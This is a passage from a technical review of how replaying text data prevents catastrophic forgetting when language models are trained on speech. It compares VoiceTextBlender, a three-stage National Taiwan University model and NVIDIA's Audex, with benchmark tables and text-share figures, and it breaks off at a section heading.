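The table compares the backbone before speech training with the four speech models. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference, and higher scores are better. The recognition score is averaged over four languages, and the translation score over six directions.

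| Test | Backbone | Joint speech and text | Speech only | Speech only, frozen backbone | Speech only, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, typed (%) | 24.8 | 23.6 | 2.4 | 24.8 | 6.8 |
| BBH, typed (%) | 33.2 | 30.0 | 0.2 | 33.2 | 26.2 |
| MMLU, typed (%) | 35.5 | 34.8 | 24.6 | 35.5 | 25.9 |
| IFEval, typed (%) | 20.9 | 22.4 | 12.9 | 20.9 | 18.7 |
| Recognition (WER, %) | – | 6.3 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
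| Translation (BLEU) | – | 31.1 | 31.2 | 25.3 | 28.4 |
| Questions about financial recordings (%) | – | 82.8 | 82.8 | 2.8 | 66.6 |
| IFEval, spoken (%) | – | 19.1 | 18.1 | 15.0 | 13.5 |

Without text data, the model lost nearly all its ability on GSM8K and BBH, and its MMLU score fell to the level of guessing among four choices. The small size of the LoRA matrices did not prevent this. With text data, the scores stayed close to the backbone's. Of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, the joint model solved 311, compared with 327 for the backbone and 32 for the speech-only model.

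BBH is the exception to this close match. The joint model answered about 200 fewer of the benchmark's 6,511 questions correctly than the backbone did, a difference too large for the choice of questions to explain. Replay therefore preserved most of the reasoning score but probably not all of it. The researchers report only one run of each version, so the variation between runs is unknown.

The speech-only model scored 0.2% on BBH, well below what guessing would achieve, since many of the questions have only a few possible answers. The model must often have failed to answer in the format the scoring program accepts. This fits the idea that speech training can hide abilities by changing how a model responds, as it did in SALMONN, but the score doesn't show whether the model could still reason.

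The speech-only training data still included the mixed-modal examples. These have the same kind of written answers as ordinary instruction data, and many of their prompts are partly typed. They made up about 7% of the speech sampling weight, but scores on the typed tests still collapsed. They may have partly protected the IFEval score, which fell by less than half. An IFEval prompt is a single request, much like an Alpaca or Magpie prompt, whereas the other three tests put several worked examples before each question. The researchers did not train a version without mixed-modal data, so this explanation is untested.

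The joint and speech-only models performed almost equally on speech tasks. Adding text to the training lowered BLEU from 30.6 to 29.6 for English to German, the largest loss in translation, and raised it from 24.9 to 25.6 for Spanish to English. Following spoken instructions improved by one percentage point, which is too little to establish a benefit from a single run.

Żelasko and colleagues had already found an even starker contrast in a model that only translates. Its average BLEU on typed text was 39.4 before speech training and zero after training on speech translation alone. When the training also included text translation, the score was 39.6. The model trained only on speech translation could still translate speech, scoring 33.9 BLEU, but it had lost the ability to translate typed input. Joint training raised the speech score slightly, to 34.4. The replayed text taught the same task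 as the speech data, which may explain why both scores held up so well.

VoiceTextBlender also outperformed larger speech models on most of the speech tests. Its English WER was 7.9%, compared with 8.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-Audio and 17.1% for the larger SALMONN. On spoken IFEval, it scored 19.1%, compared with 14.0% for Qwen2-Audio and 11.3% for SALMONN. The speech-only version also has these advantages, so replay does not explain them. The speech data may have helped with recognition, since it included Common Voice, the source of the test recordings. Qwen2-Audio did better on AIR-Bench, which includes questions about emotion and speaker identity, topics that VoiceTextBlender's training did not cover.

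### Freezing the backbone, or training it later

Freezing the backbone preserved every text score exactly but hurt speech skills. Transcription and translation scores were moderately worse, but the frozen model answered only 2.8% of the questions about financial recordings correctly. It may have transcribed these recordings instead of answering, which would score near zero because copying what the speaker said earns no credit. Peng and colleagues conclude that the backbone itself has to adapt to speech.

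Another way of freezing the backbone works better, at least for recognition. Yano and colleagues inserted new layers between the frozen layers of their 1.7-billion-parameter model and trained only the new layers and the embeddings of the speech tokens. When the new layers were of a type designed for speech, the model's WER on clean recordings was 2.3%, the same as with full fine-tuning, and its average text score fell by 6.8 points, about a fifth of the loss from full fine-tuning. Removing the new layers restores the original text model exactly. The method uses no replay, though they note that developers could combine the two. They did not train on spoken questions, which were the frozen VoiceTextBlender's weakest point.

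The two-stage version of VoiceTextBlender first trained the encoder and adapter for 100,000 steps with the backbone frozen. It then trained the backbone's LoRA matrices for another 15,000 steps, still without text-only data. Fitting the adapter to the backbone first was meant to leave the backbone less to learn. Speech scores improved over the frozen-backbone version on nearly every test, but GSM8K fell to 6.8% and MMLU to about chance. BBH and IFEval held up better.

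The BBH score is 26.2% here but 0.2% in the single-stage speech-only model, which suggests that some abilities survive a short period of speech training but not a longer one. However, the two versions also differ in how well trained the adapter was when the backbone started to change, so the number of steps may not fully explain the gap.

Peng and colleagues did not try text replay in the second stage alone, so their experiments show that text data matters, but not that a single stage is better than two stages with the same text.

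### From typed conversations to spoken ones

VoiceTextBlender can hold multi-turn conversations that mix speech and text, although its speech data is single-turn. In one demonstration, the user types a request for three suggestions and attaches a recording about having a headache. After the model replies, the user types a request for one more, and the model adds a fourth item to its list. The user then asks aloud where to find doctors near Santa Clara, and the model answers.

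The model probably combines two skills it learned from different data. Text conversations train it to use earlier turns when replying, so it can continue a list or work out what "one more" refers to. Mixed-modal examples train it to treat a recording as if its words were typed. Once a recording affects the backbone much as its transcript would, the model can apply what it learned from typed conversations to ones that include spoken turns.

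If this is right, replay can supply conversational skills missing from the speech data as well as preserve typed abilities. But the only evidence is a few demonstrations. The researchers did not score multi-turn conversations or report how the speech-only version handled them. Gemma had also learned from the same conversations before speech training, so replay may only have maintained a skill the model already had.

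Other demonstrations suggest that the model is similarly flexible with single requests. It transcribed a recording when asked to "write down" its content, although every recognition training example had used "transcribe". It translated from Spanish to French, although all its translation training was to or from English. It could also format its answers as requested.

### Limits of the evidence

All the joint results use a text sampling weight of 0.15. They show that this weight can be enough, but not whether half as much would be enough or whether more would close the gap on BBH. Other training runs can need much more text. In Audex's single-stage run, text scores dropped sharply midway with a text blending ratio of 0.75, and Kong and colleagues had to raise it to 0.88.

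The backbone was small and started with low scores, which left little room for forgetting to lower them. It solved about a quarter of the GSM8K problems, and its MMLU score was only ten points above chance. Stronger models have abilities that these scores cannot reflect, such as long chains of reasoning, and such a model might lose these while keeping its simpler skills.

Preservation may also have been easier than usual, because the replayed text was the backbone's own fine-tuning data, which most developers do not have.

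Alignment is a larger gap. The backbone had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, so the experiment cannot show whether replay preserves what preference training adds. Peng and colleagues warn that the lack of reinforcement learning from human feedback may lead to made-up or unexpected answers. They also did not test whether the model refuses harmful requests, typed or spoken. In the demonstration about finding doctors, the model says "I can't provide medical advice" before it lists places to look, but the request was harmless, so this isn't evidence that the model refuses harmful ones.

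### Later systems

NVIDIA used some of the same ingredients in a larger system that can listen and speak at the same time. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes a model with a 9-billion-parameter backbone and two stages of training. The first stage converts written passages into artificial dialogues by assigning sentences alternately to the user and the assistant, and synthesises both voices. The loss in this stage gives no weight to text-only data. The second stage teaches the model to follow instructions, take turns and use software tools, and its loss is

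L = 0.5 · (L_reply + L_tools) + 0.5 · L_text,

where L_reply is the loss on the written form of the spoken reply, L_tools is the loss on calls to software tools, and L_text is the ordinary loss on text-only data. The data loader again chooses among the datasets at random according to their weights.

The text coefficient of 0.5 is not directly comparable to VoiceTextBlender's sampling weight, though it is more than three times as large. Inside L_reply, each content token counts five times as much as a padding token, and the token that starts a turn counts 12.5 times as much. These multipliers can make the speech part of the gradient larger than it would be from the equal coefficients alone.

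*NAVER LABS Europe Submission to the Instruction-following 2026 Short Track* (2026) also uses joint training, but only as the last stage. The developers first trained a projector to map speech into the backbone's embedding space and, separately, trained LoRA matrices on text-based translation and question answering. They then loaded both into one model and trained them together on a mix of speech and text tasks. They report that adding text consistently improved the final model. The text came from the tasks they wanted the model to perform, so it could have improved the results by teaching those tasks as well as by preventing forgetting.

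Both systems add a stage before joint training, whereas VoiceTextBlender trains in a single stage. They are similar to VoiceTextBlender, but their developers may not have built on its recipe.

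## Replay across successive speech-training stages

Peng and colleagues trained VoiceTextBlender on all its data at once, but many developers train speech models in stages. Each new stage can overwrite speech skills learned in earlier stages as well as the model's text abilities. At Interspeech 2025, Hsiao and colleagues at National Taiwan University presented tests of replay on a model that learned speech recognition, then synthesis, then spoken question answering.

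### Three stages and a growing replay set

The backbone is the text part of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Hsiao and colleagues added 10,000 speech tokens to its vocabulary. The stages were:

1. **Recognition.** The model receives a recording with a typed instruction, such as "Please repeat the following words:", and writes the transcript. The data are the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, a public speech corpus.
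2. **Synthesis.** The same recordings and transcripts swap roles. The model writes one word, produces the speech tokens for it, and moves on to the next word. Without this alternation, training often failed to converge.
3. **Spoken question answering.** The model hears a question, transcribes it, writes an answer, and then gives the answer again in alternating words and speech tokens. The questions and answers come from the text dataset Magpie-Air, read aloud by a synthesis program. The researchers left out topics such as mathematics and code, which are hard to speak.

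At each stage, replay adds a random sample from every earlier dataset:

D′ᵢ = Dᵢ ∪ Sample(D₀, s·|Dᵢ|) ∪ … ∪ Sample(Dᵢ₋₁, s·|Dᵢ|)

Here Dᵢ is the dataset for stage i, |Dᵢ| is its number of examples, and D₀ is the backbone's original training data. With s = 0.005, each earlier dataset supplies five examples for every 1,000 new ones. Stage i has i earlier datasets, counting D₀, so replay makes up i·s / (1 + i·s) of the examples and text-only replay makes up s / (1 + i·s).

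| Stage | Replayed data | All replay (% of examples) | Text-only replay (% of examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recognition | Text | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2. Synthesis | Text, recognition | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 3. Spoken question answering | Text, recognition, synthesis | 1.48 | 0.49 |

This is very little text. VoiceTextBlender gave text a sampling weight of 15%. Even if that weight is interpreted so that text makes up only 4.2% of its examples, that share is more than eight times the share here. Long text answers could raise text's share of the loss, but probably not in the third stage, where the batch size was one, so each example counts equally if the code averages the loss within batches.

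The researchers did not have Llama's original data, so they used Magpie-Air for D₀ as well. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model in the same series, generated that dataset, so it should be closer to the backbone's style than most proxy data.

### With and without replay

The table gives accuracy after all three stages. The last column shows the fraction of the accuracy loss that replay prevented, calculated as (with replay − without) / (original − without). IFEval's prompt-level score counts a prompt as correct only if the answer meets all its requirements, while the instruction-level score counts each requirement separately.

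| Test | Original (%) | Without replay (%) | With replay (%) | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Questions, typed | 70.0 | 14.3 | 66.3 | 93% |
| Web Questions, typed | 61.5 | 3.6 | 55.2 | 89% |
| Trivia QA, typed | 78.9 | 6.0 | 66.4 | 83% |
| IFEval, prompt level | 67.1 | 9.2 | 47.5 | 66% |
| IFEval, instruction level | 77.1 | 20.1 | 57.9 | 66% |
| LLaMA-Questions, spoken question, text answer | – | 7.3 | 50.3 | – |
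| LLaMA-Questions, spoken question and answer | – | 8.0 | 28.7 | – |
| Trivia QA, spoken question, text answer | – | 3.1 | 25.2 | – |
| Trivia QA, spoken question and answer | – | 1.9 | 11.1 | – |

Without replay, the model lost most of its ability to answer typed questions and didn't learn to answer spoken ones well either. Replay improved both. In VoiceTextBlender, by contrast, adding text data had little effect on most speech scores. The difference may be that the first model transcribes the question and writes an answer before it speaks, so losing the ability to answer in text also makes its spoken answers worse.

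With replay, accuracy was still much lower on spoken questions than on typed ones. On Trivia QA, it was 66.4% for typed questions, 25.2% for spoken questions, and 11.1% when both the question and the answer were spoken. The last figure also includes errors by Whisper, the speech recognition model that transcribed the spoken answers for scoring.

The large effect of half a percent of text has precedents in text-only training. *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning* (2019) found that one replayed example per hundred new ones was enough for models learning text classification and question answering in sequence. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a model trained on repeated solutions to reasoning problems dropped 36.1 points after twenty further updates on instruction data. Including two of its old examples in each batch of 32 reduced the drop to 3.8 points.

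### Why synthesis does the most damage

Hsiao and colleagues also tested the model's text abilities after each stage. Without replay, scores on both question answering and IFEval fell most during the synthesis stage. Question-answering scores then recovered slightly in the third stage, perhaps because the model was writing answers again. With replay, the scores declined only a little over the three stages.

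One likely reason is that synthesis requires the model to produce thousands of tokens that weren't in its original vocabulary, while recognition only requires ordinary text. Kong and colleagues describe producing these new tokens as an entirely new task that needs more training. The alternating format also creates a more direct conflict with text generation. After each written word, the correct next token is a speech token, whereas in normal writing it would be more text, so synthesis training lowers the probability of the continuations that typed answers need.

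Hsiao and colleagues' choice of which weights to train may have made this worse. *MOSS-Speech* (2025), which describes a model that produces speech without writing text first, compared a network's internal vectors for the same sentence in spoken and written form. In a 28-layer network, the two became more alike over the first 11 layers, stayed fairly similar for the next 14, and diverged in the last three. The final layers seem to specialise in producing one kind of output, so the 36-layer MOSS-Speech model has a separate copy of its last four layers for speech. Hsiao and colleagues used the same final layers for speech and text. They trained the last five self-attention layers in full, along with the embeddings and the output heads, and used LoRA for the rest of the attention weights. Training on speech synthesis could therefore change many of the weights that produce text. Kong and colleagues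 found that training the text embeddings hurt text quality even in Audex's short warm-up stage, and froze them there.

These results don't prove that synthesis is inherently more harmful than recognition. Synthesis always came second, after two passes through the recognition data, so some of the damage may have built up from the first stage. Training synthesis first would help separate the two effects.

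Wang and colleagues' study of weight importance allows a rough comparison. Full fine-tuning without replay lowered their 8-billion-parameter model's score on typed LLaMA-Questions by only 4.7 points. The LLaMA-Omni design they used freezes the backbone while the model learns to generate speech, so synthesis training cannot damage the backbone. But their model also trained on spoken conversations with full text answers, which are less narrow than transcripts. Yano and colleagues' model lost most of its text ability from recognition training alone, so leaving out synthesis does not guarantee that a model keeps its text ability.

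### Merging and LoRA scaling

Hsiao and colleagues compared replay with two remedies that take less compute and are applied after training. Merging combined the weights of the original model with those saved after each stage, either by simple averaging or by TIES and DARE, which discard some of the weight changes first. Scaling reduced the LoRA factor α from 16 to 15 or 14. With these remedies alone, accuracy on typed LLaMA-Questions was between 4.0% and 19.3%, compared with 14.3% with no remedy and 66.3% with replay. Combining averaging with replay raised the prompt-level IFEval score from 47.5% to 50.3%, a gain of about 15 of the test's 541 prompts, but lowered accuracy on LLaMA-Questions with spoken answers from 28.7% to 16.7%. Combining scaling with replay left that accuracy unchanged and moved most other scores up or down by a few points. Replay worked clearly better than the alternatives,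 but they were tested only at very mild settings. The average gave 90% of the weight to the final model and only 2% to the original. Lowering α to 14 shrinks the LoRA changes by an eighth and doesn't affect the weights that the researchers trained in full. They tried only two values of α because their computing resources were limited.

### Which part of replay helped

Magpie-Air supplied both the replayed text and the spoken questions of the third stage, so the model with replay had already trained on similar material, and perhaps some of the same questions, during the first two stages. This earlier exposure could have raised its scores on spoken questions but is unlikely to be the main explanation. In the third stage, the model without replay learned to write answers to every spoken question in the set, about 200 times as many answers as text replay added at that stage, yet it scored only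 7.3% on spoken LLaMA-Questions. Replaying text from an unrelated source would show how much the overlap mattered.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from text. Only the first stage replays text alone, and the worst forgetting comes later, when the replayed data also includes earlier speech tasks. For typed questions and IFEval, the text examples are the more plausible cause, since recognition and synthesis examples don't require the model to answer anything. The cause is harder to judge for spoken questions because the model has to transcribe a question before answering it, so replayed recognition examples could explain much of the rise from 7.3% to 50.3%.

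Other work shows that replaying speech can protect speech skills without any text replay. In *MEUSLI*, replayed recordings protected the earlier languages while the model learned Ukrainian, on which it reached a WER of 17.56%. In *MoST*, Lou, Yang and You (2026) mixed "a substantial portion" of the recognition and synthesis data from the first of two training stages into the instruction tuning of the second, to keep the basic speech skills. Running the three-stage experiment twice more, once replaying only text and once only speech, would show what each contributes.

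Hsiao and colleagues also tested only one value of s. Their results show that a small sample can prevent most of the forgetting on factual questions, but they do not show whether a larger sample would have preserved more of the IFEval score.

### Why facts recover better than instruction following

Replay prevented 83% to 93% of the loss on factual questions but only 66% on IFEval. This may be partly because of how the tests score answers. A factual answer can be correct if it includes the right name or date, even if it is clumsy, too long or in the wrong format. On IFEval, a response can fail because of one mistake in length or layout. A model that has started producing more transcripts and short, spoken-style replies could therefore still answer factual questions correctly but fail many of IFEval's checks.

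The replayed text may also have covered the two abilities unequally. General questions and answers give a model plenty of practice at recalling facts, but few probably contain the precise requirements that IFEval tests. At 0.5% of the examples, the rarer kinds of instruction would hardly appear. The original Llama was also trained on preference data, and replayed answers may not fully reproduce the effects of that training. Hsiao and colleagues did not test any of these explanations.

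Instruction following was the more fragile ability in other speech models too. Hsu and colleagues' model lost 12 points on IFEval but only 4.2 on MMLU and none on GSM8K. But its training data included GSM8K and questions related to MMLU, which probably protected those scores. *Speech-IFEval* (2025), a test built to separate instruction following from speech perception, found severe losses in SALMONN and LTU-AS even though both used LoRA. VoiceTextBlender is a counterexample because it kept its IFEval score on typed prompts, but it replayed far more text and its backbone already scored low on IFEval.

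### Later staged training

The closest follow-up is *Exploring Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in Training Speech-to-Speech Spoken Language Models* (Hsiao, 2025), a master's thesis by the original study's first author. It used the same three stages and added L2 regularization, which penalizes large changes to the weights. Replay again best preserved text knowledge and recognition accuracy. The thesis introduced a measure of how natural the speech sounded, on which L2 regularization did best, though with a modest drop in text performance. The results support the earlier ranking but are not an independent replication.

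The MOSS-Speech team froze the text backbone at first and used replay later. They trained only the new speech components, then unfroze the backbone and trained for two passes over the speech data and a tenth of a pass over a set of educational web text. *Preserving Speech-to-Text LLM Capabilities in Speech-to-Speech Generation* (2026) avoids the need for replay by training speech generation in a separate branch and keeping the backbone frozen throughout.

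Merging has also worked better in later systems than the 2025 comparison suggests, probably because their developers continued training afterwards. *Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage at a high learning rate, which teaches the model speech quickly but damages its text knowledge. The developers then merge the original text model back in and train again at a lower rate. This second round of training can repair speech skills weakened by merging, whereas Hsiao and colleagues did not train their models further after merging. The developers of *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) also merge the speech-trained model with the source text model, but they add replay by fine-tuning the result on audio and text instructions together. Without further training, the balance between speech and text skills depends on the merging weights alone. In *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional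 Powers*, giving the speech changes more weight improved performance on speech tasks but lowered scores on text questions.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Continual Learning for Speech and Audio* that combining methods has become the norm in training speech models after pre-training, because no single method protects every ability at once. They also note that this consensus came from practice, without a complete theory behind it. Systems that combine methods change several things together, so their results can't show how much replay contributed.

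## How much text is needed

VoiceTextBlender and the three-stage model from National Taiwan University each used a single text share, so neither shows how changing it would affect results. The most direct evidence comes from Audex, the NVIDIA model that replays its backbone's own fine-tuning text. Kong and colleagues changed the share of text in two of Audex's training runs and tracked the effect on text scores. They also used a far larger share of text than the other two projects. Text made up 59% to 88% of tokens in Audex's main stages, compared with a sampling weight of 15% in VoiceTextBlender and 0.5% of examples in the three-stage experiment.

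### Audex and its data

Audex's backbone, Nemotron-Cascade-2, is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. An encoder turns sound into 25 vectors a second, and a small adapter feeds them to the backbone. For audio output, Kong and colleagues added 65,536 speech tokens and 8,192 tokens for music and other sounds, which enlarged the vocabulary by more than half. The same layers predict text and audio, and every weight in the backbone is trainable during the main stages.

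| Data | Examples (millions) | Tokens (billions) | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text fine-tuning data | 33 | 303.0 | 9,200 |
| Speech synthesis | 147 | 81.0 | 550 |
| Music and sound generation | 12 | 24.7 | 2,100 |
| Audio understanding | 49 | 29.9 | 610 |
| Speech recognition | 95 | 22.5 | 240 |
| Speech translation | 58 | 16.8 | 290 |
| Total | 394 | 477.9 | 1,200 |

Text makes up 8% of the examples but 63% of the tokens because the average text example is almost 40 times as long as the average recognition example. Text examples are longer because they include long documents, step-by-step reasoning and agents using software tools. The token count includes input audio, which the model does not predict. Without it, text is 72% of the tokens.

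### Text shares by stage

Kong and colleagues started from the backbone after its text SFT and added audio in three stages, all of which include text. The first, a warm-up, trains only the adapter and the embeddings of the new audio tokens. The second trains the whole backbone to generate speech and other sounds. The third keeps those tasks and adds audio understanding, recognition and translation.

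The single-stage run described earlier has the same kind of warm-up, followed by all the text and audio tasks together.

They list the text weights of each stage without a unit, but the sizes of the datasets show that the weights are shares of tokens. In the last of the three stages, for example, the model goes through the text 1.5 times, the audio-understanding data twice and everything else once:

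text: 1.5 × 303.0 = 454.5 billion tokens

all data: 454.5 + 2 × 29.9 + 22.5 + 16.8 + 81.0 + 24.7 = 659.3 billion tokens

text share: 454.5 / 659.3 = 69%

The same calculation with examples in place of tokens gives 11%.

| Stage | Passes through the text | Text share of tokens | Text share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 0.5 | 44% | 6% |
| Generation | 0.5 | 59% | 9% |
| Generation and understanding | 1.5 | 69% | 11% |
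| Single stage, at the start | 2.0 (planned) | 75% | 14% |
| Single stage, after an increase | – | 88% | about 29% |

Audex uses square-root averaging, so neither column is exactly the weight of text in the loss. Based on the average lengths above, text would have roughly 45% of the loss weight in the stage where it has 69% of the tokens, if text and audio examples share the same packed sequences.

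Replay on this scale roughly tripled the number of training tokens. The generation stage and the one after it processed about 917 billion tokens, of which 606 billion were text. Without the text, the same audio training would have taken 311 billion.

### What happened with less text

In the stage that adds audio understanding, Kong and colleagues compared text weights of 0.69 and 0.56. The lower weight caused considerable losses on the text benchmarks. The two weights differ by more than they appear to, because 0.69 means 2.2 text tokens for each non-text token, while 0.56 means only 1.3.

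A text weight of 0.56 was too little in the later stage, although a similar weight, 0.59, had worked in the generation stage. The researchers suggest that the later stage needs more text because many of its audio tasks have written answers. Speech synthesis trains the model to produce audio tokens, whereas recognition and audio questions train it to write short texts, which may interfere more directly with how it usually writes. But the model also processed 2.6 times as many tokens in the later stage, so the comparison does not show why 0.56 was too little.

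The single-stage run, which began with a text weight of 0.75, failed more abruptly. Text scores held up for the first half of training, then collapsed between 50% and 60% of the way through. Kong and colleagues restarted from the last checkpoint before the collapse with different random seeds, and the scores collapsed again between 60% and 80% of the way through. When they returned to that checkpoint and raised the text weight to 0.88, text scores fell only slightly or not at all.

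The collapse recurred, so an unlucky batch of data probably didn't cause it. In a planned run of about 811 billion tokens, a weight of 0.75 looked sufficient for roughly 400 billion tokens before it failed, so a trial on a tenth of the data would have missed the problem.

The 88% may overstate how much replay is needed, though. Kong and colleagues report no weights between 0.75 and 0.88, so 0.80 might have been enough, and they used 0.88 only for the later part of the run. They also do not report trying a lower learning rate instead. The run started from a model that had never been through SFT, so part of the 88% was ordinary post-training to teach instruction following and long reasoning for the first time, rather than replay to protect what the model already knew.

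### Where more text did not help

Even with the higher weight, the single-stage model almost always failed to find facts hidden in documents of 256,000 tokens. On most other text tests it scored close to the multi-stage model, and it did slightly better on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (78.4% against 77.5%).

Kong and colleagues conclude that single-stage training breaks the model's attention over long contexts. But the damage may appear only beyond a certain length. On AA-LCR, which asks questions about document collections averaging about 100,000 tokens, the single-stage model scored 29.8% and the multi-stage model 27.0%. The replayed text stopped at 200,000 tokens, so a higher text weight repeated these examples more often without adding longer ones. The multi-stage model started from the backbone's own SFT checkpoint, which may have seen longer texts. This explanation fits both results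 but is untested.

The warm-up gave a clearer example of text data failing to preserve a model's text ability. Kong and colleagues compared their method, which freezes the embeddings of ordinary text tokens, with three variants that let those embeddings change. The rest of the backbone stayed frozen in every variant.

| Warm-up method | MMLU-Pro (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
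| Text embeddings frozen | 78.9 | 73.8 | 93.2 |
| All embeddings trained | 71.2 | 62.3 | 71.8 |
| Text embeddings frozen, then trained | 65.1 | – | – |
| All embeddings trained, with more text | 59.7 | – | – |

When the text embeddings could change, the score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell by 21 points, even though text was a large part of the mix. The MMLU-Pro score was even lower when the mix contained more text. In the next stage, the model whose embeddings had all been trained recovered some of its text ability within the first 10% to 20% of training, but it never caught up with the model whose text embeddings had stayed frozen.

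A likely reason is the learning rate. Its maximum in the warm-up was 2 × 10⁻³, a hundred times higher than in the later stages. Such large steps suit new embeddings, which start as random numbers, but they can damage embeddings that are already trained. The earlier estimate of how one training step changes the text loss holds only for small steps. A large step can move the weights past values that worked, even when the text gradient points in the right direction. Text examples also contain far more text tokens than audio examples do, so extra text means more updates to the embeddings at risk. Freezing the embeddings solved the problem, which adding more text had not done, but Kong and colleagues did not test a lower rate with unfrozen embeddings, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

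### How much text ability Audex kept

The next table compares Audex with its backbone and Qwen3-Omni with its text-only counterpart, using results that Kong and colleagues collected. Qwen3-Omni comes from Alibaba's Qwen team and accepts text, images, audio and video. The figures are for the versions that reason before answering, run without software tools.

| Test (%) | Audex's backbone | Audex | Qwen3 (text only) | Qwen3-Omni |
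|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 92.4 | 91.2 | 85.0 | 73.7 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 94.6 | 92.2 | 71.4 | 60.4 |
| IMO AnswerBench (mathematics) | 79.3 | 81.1 | 65.7 | 59.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 87.2 | 85.3 | 66.0 | 59.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 79.8 | 78.9 | 80.9 | 80.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 76.1 | 74.9 | 73.4 | 73.1 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 39.1 | 39.3 | 51.8 | 11.0 |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 40.3 | 41.3 | 47.2 | 27.2 |

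Audex scored within about two and a half points of its backbone on every test here and outperformed it on three. Results were similar on tasks that require an agent to use tools. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs, Audex scored 48.2% and the backbone scored 50.2%.

These final scores came after a round of text-only reinforcement learning, so they don't isolate the effect of replay. The warm-up results allow a cleaner comparison. The warm-up kept the text embeddings and the rest of the backbone frozen, so the first row of the warm-up table shows how well the model handled text before audio training changed the backbone. After the two main audio stages and before reinforcement learning, MMLU-Pro had fallen from 78.9% to 77.5% and AIME from 93.2% to 91.7%, while GPQA-Diamond was unchanged at 73.8%. Replay therefore preserved nearly all of the model's performance on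 these three tests without help from later training. Kong and colleagues did not train a version without text, so it is unknown how much loss replay prevented.

Qwen3-Omni kept its knowledge scores but lost 11 points on each of the two mathematics competitions. It lost even more on AA-LCR, the long-document test, though forgetting is probably not the main cause. Kong and colleagues list the model's context length as 64,000 tokens, which is shorter than the average AA-LCR document set.

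A controlled experiment with Qwen3-Omni suggests that the mathematics losses did not come from too little text. Text made up about 25% of the tokens in the model's main pre-training stage, far less than in Audex. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares a text-only model with an "Omni" model of the same size that also trained on images, audio and video. Both were pre-trained on identical text, with matching learning-rate schedules and the same number of passes through the text. Before post-training, the Omni model scored 91.4% on GSM8K, against 90.8% for the text-only model. It scored 60.4% against 60.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 81.7% against 81.2% on MMLU.

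Adding audio to pre-training therefore did no measurable harm when training still included all of the text. The gap in mathematics appears only in the finished models, which went through different post-training. Xu and colleagues describe Qwen3-Omni as free of degradation relative to the text-only models, which is true of the pre-trained versions but contradicted by their own results for the finished ones. The version that answers without reasoning first beat its text-only counterpart by 3.7 points on AIME but trailed it by 14 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

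The next model in the series also shows that the share of text in pre-training doesn't reliably predict how much text performance the final model loses. According to *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), text was about 21% of the tokens in the main pre-training stage, slightly less than for the previous model. Yet the larger version, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, scored 84.4% on a later HMMT competition, only 1.8 points below its text-only counterpart. It is much bigger than the previous model and uses a different post-training procedure, in which specialist models for text, vision and audio each generate training data for the final model. Either difference could affect the loss more than a few percentage points of text share.

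### Text shares in other models

Other developers have disclosed text shares across almost the whole range, but they count different things. The Qwen reports give shares of tokens, which depend on how finely a model divides up its audio. An hour of speech takes 22,500 vectors in Qwen3.5-Omni, 45,000 in Qwen3-Omni and 90,000 in Audex, so the same text and recordings would produce three different text shares. Discrete speech tokens can be even more numerous. *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers* gives the example of "How are you", which takes no more than five text tokens but about 60 to 200 speech tokens.

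*Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* (2026) describes further fine-tuning of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and counts only output tokens, with a billion each from text, audio, image and video examples. When the loss is averaged per token, counting only output tokens comes closest to measuring the weight of text in the loss, because input tokens do not contribute to it. *AR-Omni* (2026), which covers a model for text, speech and images, instead gives sampling ratios of 0.5 to 1 to 2 for text-only, text-image and text-speech data, so text-only data has a sampling weight of 0.5 / 3.5, or 14%.

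*LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes training on about 5.1 trillion tokens, with two text tokens for every audio token. The speech data also contain text, in transcripts and in passages that alternate between text and speech. If the ratio includes that text, the text-only share is below 67%.

Three other projects concern pre-training, where a model may need text to learn language as well as to retain it. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) settled on 5% text for SODA after small trials. *Latent Speech-Text Transformer* (2025) found that two text tokens per speech token gave the best compromise between speech and text scores. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) started SpeLangy from a text model and trained it on 1.67 trillion tokens, 60% of them text-only. The paper reports that the model largely kept its text abilities.

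| Model | Type of training | Text share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage model (National Taiwan University) | Fine-tuning | 0.5% | Examples |
| SODA | Pre-training | 5% | Tokens |
| AR-Omni | Pre-training | 14% | Sampling weight |
| VoiceTextBlender | Fine-tuning | 15% | Sampling weight |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | Pre-training | 21% | Tokens |
| Qwen3-Omni | Pre-training | 25% | Tokens |
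| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, fine-tuned further | Fine-tuning | 25% | Output tokens |
| SpeLangy | Continued pre-training | 60% | Tokens |
| Latent Speech-Text Transformer | Pre-training | 67% | Tokens |
| LongCat-Flash-Omni | Continued pre-training | 67% or less | Text tokens against audio tokens |
| Audex | Fine-tuning | 59–88% | Tokens |

A model can also train without text-only data. *OmniVinci* (2025) lists about 24 million training samples under speech, sound, and image or video, with no text-only category. Many of those samples have written answers, which may protect some text abilities. But VoiceTextBlender's speech-only version also trained on written answers and still lost most of its reasoning scores.

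Most of these figures are amounts that developers chose, and they do not show that less text would have failed. A high share of text may reflect caution or a large supply of good text as much as need.

### Why workable shares differ so much

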